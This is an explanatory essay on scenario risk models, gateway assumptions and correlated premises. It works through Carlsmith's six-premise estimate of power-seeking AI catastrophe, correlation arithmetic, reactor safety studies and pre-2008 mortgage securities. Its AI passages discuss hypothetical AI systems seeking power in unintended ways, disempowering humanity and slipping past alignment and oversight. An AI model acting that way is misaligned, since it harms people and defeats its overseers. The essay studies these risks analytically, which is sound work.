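# Correlated gateway assumptions in scenario risk models: how to find the assumptions that most change the forecast

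## What is a scenario risk model, and what is a gateway assumption?

A scenario risk model computes the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of the assumptions that lead to it. Such models are useful when past cases can't supply a reliable frequency. Engineers build them for rare events, such as the meltdown of a reactor core, and forecasters build them for events without precedent, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. The modeler writes down how the event could come about, assigns a probability to each step, and combines these using the rules of probability.

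The method grew up in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the middle of the twentieth century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the accident, such as core damage, and works backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate marks a step that requires several failures together, and an OR gate marks a step that any one of several failures can cause. An event tree starts with an initial mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards, branching wherever a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. Analysts assign probabilities to the parts of either diagram and use them to calculate the probability of the accident.

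*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation assesses how likely and how severe that harm is. The paper takes its notion of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who define a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A model of one named catastrophe fixes the consequences in advance, so only the scenario and its likelihood remain open to dispute.

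This method is hard to apply to AI. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can list the ways a system may fail, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings. Analysts also can't check the result against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. Jackson and colleagues still think it is useful to build the model before adding numbers, because doing so exposes hidden assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks.

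### Premises and how they combine

The unit of a scenario risk model is the premise, a single yes-or-no assumption such as "The 8:15 train will leave on time." In a diagram of the model, each premise is a node.

In a conjunctive model, the outcome occurs only if every premise is true. For example, a traveller makes a connection only if the first train is punctual and the second has a free seat. In a disjunctive model, any one of several premises is enough. An employee is late if the alarm fails, the car does not start, or roadworks block the bridge. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a conjunctive outcome can be no more probable than its least probable premise, and a disjunctive outcome can be no less probable than its most probable one. The choice of form therefore constrains the forecast before anyone has entered a number.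 The entry also calls both forms simplifications. A disaster might occur if C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is true, and most real disasters probably combine the two forms in some such way.

The model can use two kinds of probability. A marginal probability assumes nothing about the other premises. For example, the chance that the referee calls off the match on an ordinary Saturday is 25%. A conditional probability assumes that certain other premises are true or false. For example, the chance that the referee calls off the match given heavy rain is 80%. Mathematicians write a conditional probability as P(B | A), where the bar means "given".

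The rule for a conjunctive model uses the conditional kind:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This holds exactly, no matter how strongly the premises depend on each other. If the chance of heavy rain is 30%, the chance of heavy rain and a lost match is 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities instead gives 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5%, which is far too low because that shortcut works only when the premises are independent.

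### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021). The report uses a conjunctive model to estimate the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

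Carlsmith considers what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand, reasonably accurately, how gaining or keeping power over humans would affect those plans. His argument and 2021 figures are as follows.

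| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given all the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. | 40% | 20.8% |
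| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with severe effects (more than $1 trillion of damage in all, say). | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

This gives his headline figure of about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so it does not show which ones had changed.

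Every figure after the first is conditional on the premises before it, and much confusion about the argument comes from forgetting this. The 40% for premise 5 is the probability that AI will disempower humanity if people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to do so, find safe ones much harder to build, and have already suffered damage on the scale of several Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith's overall probability of disempowerment is the product at the end of the fifth row, 5.4%, plus a little for routes that skip one of the earlier premises.

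Carlsmith's 65% estimate for premise 4, a trillion-dollar failure, is conditional on the earlier premises. It is that high largely because premises 2 and 3, if true, describe a world in which developers are probably building systems that would misbehave but are still tempting to deploy. A reader who rejects premise 3 may find 65% absurd without disagreeing with the estimate, since it applies only if premise 3 is true. Disagreeing with Carlsmith about premise 4 means assuming the first three premises are true and still arriving at a different probability. He concedes that people may find this hard to do. Whether long chains of premises bias an estimate is a separate dispute.

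He also treats these numbers as rough. When he multiplied low and high guesses for the premises in the same way, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day. Variation that large is a reason to find out which premises cause it.

Not everyone accepts the conjunctive form. The wiki entry contrasts Carlsmith with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who in 2022 described AI ruin as disjunctive, meaning that any one of many separate conditions would be enough to cause it. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a self-described speculative post, reconciles the two views by suggesting that the risk from any single AI project is conjunctive and fairly low, while the risk from all projects over time is disjunctive and higher. To use invented numbers, if each of twenty projects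 had a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, and their fates were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all twenty projects relied on the same safety technique, they would tend to succeed or fail together.

### Gateway assumptions

That safety technique is a simple example of a gateway assumption, a premise that many or all pathways to the outcome depend on. If the premise is false, none of those pathways can lead to the outcome. For example, if every road into a town crosses the same bridge, "the bridge is open" is a gateway assumption for reaching the town.

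"Gateway assumption" is not an established technical term, but fault-tree analysis can define the idea precisely. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident but would not be if any one of them were removed. In the strictest sense, a gateway is a premise that belongs to every minimal cut set, so without it the accident cannot happen in the model. Every premise is a gateway in a purely conjunctive model, which requires all of them, while none is in a purely disjunctive model with two or more separate premises, where any one is enough. The concept becomes informative in mixed models, where only two or three of dozens of nodes may lie on every pathway.

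A premise can be a gateway in a model without being strictly necessary for the outcome in the world. All six of Carlsmith's premises are gateways in his model, because it multiplies their probabilities and a zero for any one makes the result zero. But he points out that catastrophe could happen even if some of them were false. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of premise 2, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power. His 5% is therefore a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. He would still be much less worried if one of the six proved false, so in his view they are close to being gateways in the world too.

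Three more familiar terms overlap with "gateway assumption". A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast or narrow a disagreement between two people. Cruxes vary from person to person, so premise 3 may be a crux for a reader who is undecided about it but not for one who is already sure. In scenario planning, a group of methods for testing strategies against several possible futures, a "critical uncertainty" is generally a factor that matters a great deal and whose direction is still open. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends these methods for AI governance as a complement to forecasting. A key driver is any factor with a strong influence on the outcome, even if it is perfectly predictable or isn't a yes-or-no matter. All three terms can apply whether or not every pathway to an outcome runs through the same point.

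### Why a gateway may not be decisive

The structure of the model determines whether an assumption is a gateway. An assumption is decisive if the forecast would change a great deal, on a stated measure, depending on whether the assumption is true. A gateway assumption is not necessarily decisive, though it is easy to assume that it is.

Suppose Carlsmith's list also included a premise that everyone takes for granted, that the world will go on manufacturing computer chips, with a probability of 99%. With the other six probabilities unchanged, the forecast would be 5.09% instead of 5.14%. Confirming the new premise would raise the forecast by a twentieth of a percentage point. Refuting it would reduce the forecast to zero, but there is only a 1% chance of that. So although the whole scenario depends on chips, a year spent studying their future would most likely leave the forecast almost unchanged.

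This is also why calling an assumption decisive requires saying how decisiveness is measured. If the measure is how far the forecast falls when a premise is false, all the gateways in a conjunctive model tie, because the forecast falls to zero if any one of them is false. A useful measure also has to reflect how uncertain each premise is, which can be done in several ways.

Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, an earlier book on testing an organisation's plans, makes a similar distinction between load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions. A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would force a significant change in the plan, according to a newsletter essay also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. A vulnerable assumption is one that plausible events could make false. Dewar has planners look for the two properties separately and then rank the assumptions that have both. The parallel is inexact,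 because a load-bearing assumption supports a plan that somebody wants to succeed, whereas a gateway assumption allows an outcome that most people want to avoid. But the distinction still applies to the chip premise, which is plainly load-bearing but not very vulnerable.

Among Carlsmith's own six, premise 6 comes closest to the chip example. Raising it from 95% to certainty lifts the forecast only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Doing the same to premise 3 or premise 5, each at 40%, lifts it to 12.8%. These are also the only two that could, by themselves, have carried his estimate past 10% in 2022: either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. Certainty about premise 1 or premise 4 would have brought the total to 7.9%, and certainty about premise 2 to 6.4%. (Smaller changes to several premises at once would also have done it, and that may well be what happened.)

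A premise can also be decisive without being a gateway. In the earlier example, the disaster occurs if C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is true. If the first route has a probability of 2% and C3 has an independent probability of 30%, the disaster has a probability of about 31%. C3 is not a gateway, because the disaster can still happen through the first route. But ruling out C3 would cut the forecast from 31% to 2%, while ruling out C1 would only cut it to 30%.

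By this arithmetic, premises 3 and 5 tie for first place in Carlsmith's argument. The tie depends on the other five figures staying fixed when one figure changes, and his own reasons suggest that they would not. He gives premise 4 a high figure partly because he is pessimistic about international coordination, and he sets premise 5 at only 40% partly because the world might still organize a response after a disaster. Evidence that governments cannot coordinate would raise both figures.

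## How much does correlation between assumptions change the result?

Overlooking a correlation like the one between premises 4 and 5 in Carlsmith's argument can badly distort a forecast if the modeler multiplies marginal probabilities, but not if the modeler multiplies conditional ones.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

The rule for a conjunctive model follows from the definition of conditional probability:

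P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

For the rained-off match, P(B | A) is 24% / 30%, or 80%. Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). We can add a third premise by treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step. This works for any number of premises, and the general result is called the chain rule. The derivation doesn't depend on how the premises are related, so the product is exact if the conditional probabilities are right.

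Two premises are independent if one being true does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) = P(B). Marginal probabilities can then replace conditional ones. With three premises, P(C | A and B) must also equal P(C), and the same applies to each premise added after that.

Using an unconditional probability in place of a conditional one would make little difference in one case from Carlsmith's own numbers. In an appendix, he restates his argument without premise 2, the one about strong incentives, and lowers premise 3 from 40% to 35%, because fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy without those incentives. Since he gives premise 2 a probability of 80%, these figures imply that he would give premise 3 only about 15% if premise 2 were false (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). Premise 3 is therefore more than twice as likely if premise 2 is true. But mistakenly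 using 35% in the six-premise product would only lower the result from 5.1% to 4.5%. The error is small because premise 2 was already likely, so learning that it is true can't raise the probability of premise 3 much. Even the strongest possible correlation would raise it from 35% to only about 44%.

A more common mistake is to use the right formula but fill it with numbers that are called conditional probabilities and are really marginal ones. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds an example in a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail. Science might stall before AI becomes extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might be aligned, meaning here that its goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people might detect and disable the systems that aren't aligned.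 Someone with no idea how likely each layer is to fail might give each a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, which makes the probability of doom 6.25%.

Grossi argues that the last 50%, the chance that oversight fails, is too low. People will probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If alignment has failed, only other methods of oversight can work. He assumes that AI oversight and other methods are equally likely, which halves the chance that oversight succeeds, to 25%, and raises the probability of doom to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. Some oversight might also consist of a ban on research, which has also failed by this point in the scenario. Allowing for that raises the probability of doom to 10.4%.

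These exact figures are shaky because Grossi also assumes that aligned AI guarantees successful AI oversight. That would make oversight as probable as alignment, at 50%, but his even split gives it 25%. Still, if oversight does rely on aligned AI, he is right about the direction of the change. The error was in the numbers put into the chain rule, not in the rule itself. The person supplying them had written "50%, given that everything else has failed" without thinking about what those failures would imply.

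### What marginal probabilities can establish by themselves

Sometimes a modeler has only marginal probabilities and no idea how the premises are related. The probability that all of them are true still has limits, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ))

The upper limit holds because the premises can't all be true more often than the least probable one is. The lower limit comes from adding the chances that each premise is false. If one premise has a 10% chance of being false and another has a 20% chance, at least one is false at most 30% of the time, so both are true at least 70% of the time. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten these limits without knowing something about how the premises depend on each other. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory,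 and probability bounds analysis*, recommend such bounds to risk analysts who would otherwise assume independence out of habit.

Carlsmith's six probabilities are conditional, each assuming that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them to get 5.1%. If a reader treats them as six separate forecasts instead, the probability that all six premises are true could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, depending on how the premises are correlated. The lower bound is zero because the premises' chances of being false add up to 215%, which is more than 100%. The upper bound is 40% because the six premises together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, premises 3 and 5, at 40% each. Carlsmith's own range also tops out at 40%, but that is a coincidence.

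The top of that range is more plausible than it looks. AI systems that had taken power from nearly all of humanity would presumably have done a trillion dollars of damage, so premise 5 is very unlikely to be true without premise 4. If the marginal probability of premise 5 were 40% and that of premise 4 were 65%, the probability of both would be close to 40%, but multiplying the two gives 26%.

Modelers often know the direction of a correlation even if they can't measure its size. For example, Ferson and colleagues note that an analyst might confidently expect components with similar manufacturing and repair histories to fail together at least as often as independent ones would. If each premise is at least as probable when the earlier ones are true, the simple product becomes the lower bound. If the six figures are read as marginal probabilities, the range would shrink to between 5.1% and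 40%.

Dependence between two rare events affects the chance that both happen far more than the chance that at least one does. Ferson and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%. The chance that at least one event happens is between 0.2% and 0.3%, however the events are related. The chance that both happen is anywhere between zero and 0.1%, while independence would give 0.0002%. Assuming independence could therefore understate the chance of both by a factor of 500. This is a serious problem for backup systems, because engineers install a second pump so that an accident requires both pumps to fail.

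### An example with a shared cause

Most real cases lie between the extremes that the bounds describe. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "hard" or "easy", where "hard" might mean that making AI safe is a difficult technical problem. Three premises each have a 90% chance of being true in the hard world and a 30% chance in the easy one, and within either world they are independent. Each premise therefore has a marginal probability of 60%, the average of 90% and 30%.

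All three premises are true with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, in the hard world and 0.3³, or 2.7%, in the easy one, and the average is 37.8%. Multiplying the marginal probabilities instead gives 0.6³, or 21.6%, which is too low. The table gives the probability of each possible number of true premises.

| Premises that are true | Hard world | Easy world | Overall | If the premises were independent |
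|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 34.3% | 17.2% | 6.4% |
| One | 2.7% | 44.1% | 23.4% | 28.8% |
| Two | 24.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 43.2% |
| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 21.6% |

The chain rule gives the same answer. The hard world starts with a probability of 50%. If the first premise is true, that rises to 75%, which raises the probability of the second premise from 60% to 75%. If the second is also true, the probability of the hard world rises to 90% and that of the third premise to 84%. The probability that all three are true is therefore 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 = 37.8%. Each true premise makes the next more likely only because it is evidence that they are all in the hard world.

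In a disjunctive model, where one true premise is enough, assuming independence makes the forecast too high rather than too low. It gives a 93.6% chance that at least one premise is true, but the real figure is 82.8%. The average number of true premises is 1.8 with or without correlation, because it depends only on the marginal probabilities. Positive correlation instead moves probability from the middle rows of the table to the top row, where no premise is true, and the bottom row, where all of them are. This raises the forecast of a conjunctive model, which needs every premise to be true, and lowers the forecast of a disjunctive model, which fails only when none is.

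For two premises this trade-off is exact:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With the marginal probabilities fixed, every percentage point that "both" gains is a point that "at least one" loses.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of premises. With ten premises of the same kind, assuming independence gives a 0.6% chance that all are true, but the correct figure is 17.4%, about 29 times higher. The chance that at least one is true changes much less, from 99.99% under independence to 98.6%. But if a single true premise is enough for disaster, this raises the chance of escaping from about 0.01% to 1.4%.

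The correlation behind these gaps is moderate. Ferson and colleagues describe a way to measure the correlation between two events on the usual scale, where zero means independence:

r = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

Any two premises in the example are both true 45% of the time, so r = (0.45 − 0.36) / 0.24 = 0.375. The scale runs from −1 to 1, but the events' individual probabilities often narrow that range. For events with probabilities of 29% and 22%, r can't go below about −0.34 or above about 0.83, and entering −1 would give a negative probability of both happening.

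The marginal probabilities and r determine the chance that two premises are both true, but for three premises, even knowing r for every pair isn't enough to determine the chance that all are true. Three premises with marginal probabilities of 60% and pairwise correlations of 0.375 could all be true together with any probability from 30% to 45%. Knowing that a single shared cause explains all the correlation isn't enough either. If the cause had an 80% chance of occurring, and each premise had a 75% chance of being true when it occurred and no chance otherwise, the marginal probabilities and correlations would be the same as in the example, but the chance of all three would be 33.8% instead of 37.8%. Modelers have to supply the missing information, for example by including the cause in a Bayesian network (a diagram of premises joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for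 each) or by choosing a formula called a copula.

Correlation can also be negative, which lowers the probability that all the assumptions hold and raises the probability that at least one does. Ferson and colleagues imagine two redundant safety systems, each of which responds first to a different kind of trouble. If use wears out one while sparing the other, they may fail together less often than independent systems would. For AI, the direction of the correlation isn't always clear. Carlsmith thinks a major failure would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, which would make premise 5 less likely. But a trillion-dollar failure would also mean that the world had not responded adequately to earlier warnings, which makes premise 5 more likely. His 40% estimate for premise 5 has to account for both effects.

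### Three things called correlation

So far, "correlation" has meant that events tend to happen together. Engineers who study these common-cause failures look for causes such as floods, fires, vibration and manufacturing defects. If one such cause disables every component in a minimal cut set, it can cause the accident without any other failure, and multiplying the components' separate failure probabilities then gives a poor estimate of the risk.

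Nuclear engineers also use the word "correlation" for shared errors in their own estimates. Suppose a plant has two valves of the same make in separate buildings, with no physical link between their failures. If an engineer estimates both failure probabilities from the same data, any error in the data pushes both estimates in the same direction. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this the "state-of-knowledge correlation" and advises analysts to account for it where it matters.

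Suppose the true failure probability for this make of valve is either 1% or 9%, and the engineer considers the two equally likely. Her estimate for each valve is then 5%. The probability that both fail is the average of 1% squared and 9% squared, which is 0.41%, but multiplying her two 5% estimates gives only 0.25%. The chain rule gives the correct figure if she updates after the first failure. She should become 90% confident that the true probability is 9% and raise her estimate for the other valve to 8.2%, and 5% times 8.2% is 0.41%. The less certain she is about the failure probability the valves share, the more the simple multiplication underestimates the chance that both fail.

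Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, warns that ignoring this correlation understates both the average risk and the uncertainty around it, partly because analysts discard combinations of failures that look too improbable to count. But he also cites an industry review of plant risk assessments in which allowing for the correlation made very little difference to the totals. He explains that many different kinds of failure contribute to the risk of core damage, and that using data from the individual plant reduces the number of estimates that share a source. Wilson and Hunt (2000) go further, arguing that risk analysts misunderstand which data count as correlated and that the standard correction overstates the risk. These points offer little reassurance about a six-premise model of AI risk, where a single mistaken judgment, such as how capable AI will become, could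 distort most of the numbers.

The valve calculation uses the same arithmetic as the hard and easy worlds, but its correlation disappears once the engineer learns the true failure probability, because her two estimates no longer depend on a shared unknown. The risk of a flood that disables both valves would still correlate their failures after she learned it. This distinction is harder to draw for events that happen only once, because they have no failure rate to look up.

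Shared errors also affect the range a modeler reports. Carlsmith's range of roughly 1% to 40% comes from setting all the guesses low, then all of them high. When he instead sampled from a distribution for each premise, the range narrowed a little, but he notes that this method misses some correlations. Independent draws usually mix high guesses with low ones, while someone too pessimistic about one premise may well be too pessimistic about the rest.

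Estimates from different experts can also be correlated. Ten forecasters who have read the same reports and talked to each other may all be wrong in the same way. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation r, the group is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. If r is 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise the total above two.

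*A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which presents a software version of Carlsmith's model, points out that many arguments for a position share assumptions, so their number is a poor guide to the position's strength. It also notes that one expert on AI risk may estimate a probability at 15% when another puts it at 80%, so the software represents disagreement among experts separately from uncertainty about the outcome.

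Correlation between experts affects how much to trust their average, but it doesn't make premises 3 and 5 any more likely to be true together. However, averaging the experts' estimates for each premise separately can hide a correlation between premises. Suppose one expert gives two independent premises 80% each and another gives them 20% each. Averaging by premise gives 50% for each, and so 25% for both. Averaging the experts' probabilities for both premises together, 64% and 4%, gives 34%. The first method gives a lower result because it doesn't account for whoever is right about one premise probably being right about the other.

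## What happened when forecasters misjudged correlation?

Reactor engineers, credit rating agencies and election forecasters have all published probabilities that assumed several things were unlikely to go wrong together. Later events showed that this assumption was weak. Misjudged correlation contributed to the problems in all three fields, but it was never the only error, and how much it contributed is hard to measure.

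### Reactor safety

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated that a reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. With the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, the chance of a melt somewhere in the country would be one in 200 per year. Rasmussen's team admitted that nobody could prove they had considered every possible accident, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the risk.

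Reactors rely heavily on backup equipment, so this estimate depended on how often the backups would fail together. The team had little data on that. For some equipment, they calculated a lowest and a highest plausible probability and used the geometric mean of the two.

In 1977 the NRC appointed a group of outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) shows how this method estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to shut a reactor down. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. Rasmussen's team got a lower bound of one in a trillion by assuming that the rods fail independently. They got an upper bound of one in a million by assuming that whenever one rod fails, there is a 1% chance that all three do. The estimate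 was the square root of the product of the two bounds, or one in a billion.

The reviewers called the lower bound absurd and saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. Replacing that midpoint with an ordinary average of the same bounds raises the estimate 500-fold, to about one in two million, with no change in the facts about the rods.

The NRC's staff later estimated from experience how often the whole emergency shutdown system would fail. They knew of one such system in 659 reactor-years that had not worked when tested. With monthly tests, a broken system would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. At that failure rate, a shutdown system would fail about six of every 100,000 times it was needed. That is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate, a much smaller gap than the calculation for the three rods might suggest, although one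 failure is very little data.

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 had already shown how backups can fail together. It started in a room full of cables beneath the control room shared by Units 1 and 2. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems on Unit 1 and most of those on Unit 2, according to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016). These systems were supposed to back each other up, but the plant had broken the rules on keeping their cables apart. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the water in Unit 1 fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet above it. The operators improvised a way to keep the core cool, and no fuel melted.

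Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. In the final version of their study, which came out that October, they calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had about a 1 in 300 chance of causing a core melt. The calculation included the last four of the reactor's eleven relief valves, which failed after five and a half hours. The team treated the time of failure as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and so gave the valves a 63% chance of failing sooner. But all four valves failed because the compressed air supply they shared ran out. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 on the next tank.

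### How a small shared share takes over

The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s, is a simple way to include failures like these. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, engineers attribute a fraction β of a component's failures to shared causes and the rest to causes that affect that component alone. They also assume that a shared cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes. If each of n identical pumps fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

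P(all fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts and 5% of its failures have a shared cause.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent (per million attempts) | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared (per million attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
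| 2 | 1 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 50.0 |

With two pumps, shared causes account for 98% of the risk of total failure, even though they cause only 5% of each pump's failures. A third pump would make total failure a thousand times less likely if the pumps were independent, but in the beta-factor model it reduces the risk by less than 2%. Lowering β from 5% to 1%, perhaps by buying the second pump from another manufacturer and running its cables through another room, would reduce the two-pump figure from 50.9 to 11.0, a larger reduction than any number of extra identical pumps could achieve.

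Two pumps are more likely to fail together from a shared cause than by coincidence when β, the fraction of failures that are shared, is larger than about q, the probability that a single pump fails. For pumps that fail once in 1,000 attempts, that threshold is about 0.1%. The threshold falls as the individual pumps become more reliable.

The upper bound for the control rods was in effect a beta-factor model with β set at 1%. If Rasmussen's team had used only that bound, they would have reported a failure probability of one in a million for the three rods.

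In the beta-factor model, the chance of total failure is almost proportional to β, so an engineer who puts β at 5% when it is really 10% will underestimate that chance by about half. Data on β are scarce because shared failures are rare. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which may be reasonable for two pumps but is probably too pessimistic for eight. The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu introduced in 1987, avoids this assumption by giving separate probabilities to one component failing, two failing together, and so on.

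Lewis and colleagues argued that the main protection against shared failures was to deal with the events that start them. They listed eight kinds of event, including fires, earthquakes, floods and human error. They didn't think a better formula would be enough, and where data were poor they preferred to report bounds rather than a single number.

### Was the reactor estimate too low?

It would be easy to conclude from all this that Rasmussen's team greatly underestimated the chance of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues did not conclude that. They thought the treatment of shared failures probably made the estimate too low, but other choices had pushed it up. In particular, the team gave little credit to operators who improvise, as the operators at Browns Ferry had. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the total was too high or too low. They were certain only that the range of uncertainty around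 it was too narrow. (Rasmussen's team had put their probabilities within a factor of five either way.)

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the reviews by the electricity industry's research institute with Lewis's, goes further in defending the study. It argues that the WASH-1400 figures were at worst too optimistic by less than a factor of four and were most likely too pessimistic. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but nothing in the Lewis review rules it out.

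According to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency disavowed the study's executive summary after the criticism, and the study's methods seemed likely to fall out of use until the partial core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5%. The accident is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but one accident can't establish a rate.

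Three Mile Island doesn't show that correlation was the problem either. The accident began with a fairly minor fault and grew as a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and in September 1978, before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not given them enough attention.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

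In the years before 2008, banks used a kind of redundancy to make risky loans look safe. They pooled loans or bonds into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold claims on each pool, called tranches, ranked by priority for repayment. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the other tranches have lost everything.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds that each pay $1 and each have a 10% chance of defaulting. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do. The senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing if the defaults are independent, but a 10% chance if the bonds always default together, which makes it no safer than either bond alone.

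Banks could then repeat the process by building a CDO out of other CDOs, which bankers called a CDO-squared. The junior tranche in this example has a 19% chance of failing if defaults are independent. Combining it with an identical tranche from another pool creates a new senior tranche with only a 3.6% chance of failing, as long as the two pools are also independent. If a single cause governed both pools, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, that chance would be as high as 19%.

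The rating agencies modelled real loan pools with a Gaussian copula, and Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's all offered software that used versions of this method. For each loan, the computer draws a random number from a bell curve, and the loan defaults if the number falls below a threshold. The analyst sets the threshold to match the loan's chance of default and chooses how strongly the numbers for different loans are correlated. The computer repeats the draws many times to estimate how often losses reach each tranche.

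Coval and colleagues simulated a simplified version to test how much the correlation mattered. They used 40 pools of 100 bonds and gave each bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. They assumed that investors would recover half the value of any bond that defaulted, and set the correlation at 20% within each pool and zero between pools. These figures were illustrative, not the agencies' own. The senior tranche of each pool, which covered all losses beyond the first 12%, received the top rating, AAA. The middle tranche, which covered losses between 6% and 12%, received BBB, the lowest grade that counts as a safe investment. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared, and its own middle tranche received AAA.

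The table shows how these ratings change when one assumption changes, leaving out the plus and minus signs that agencies add to some grades.

| Assumption changed | Senior tranche of a CDO | Middle tranche of a CDO | Middle tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Correlation 40% instead of 20% | A | BB | B |
| Correlation 60% instead of 20% | BBB | B | C |
| Chance of default 7.5% instead of 5% | AAA | B | BBB |
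| Chance of default 10% instead of 5% | A | CCC | Below the scale |

A modest error about correlation is enough to turn the CDO-squared's AAA tranche into a speculative investment. Raising the correlation from 20% to 60% cuts the tranche's expected payoff by 25%, and doubling the chance of default cuts it by half. The second round of pooling magnifies errors in both estimates.

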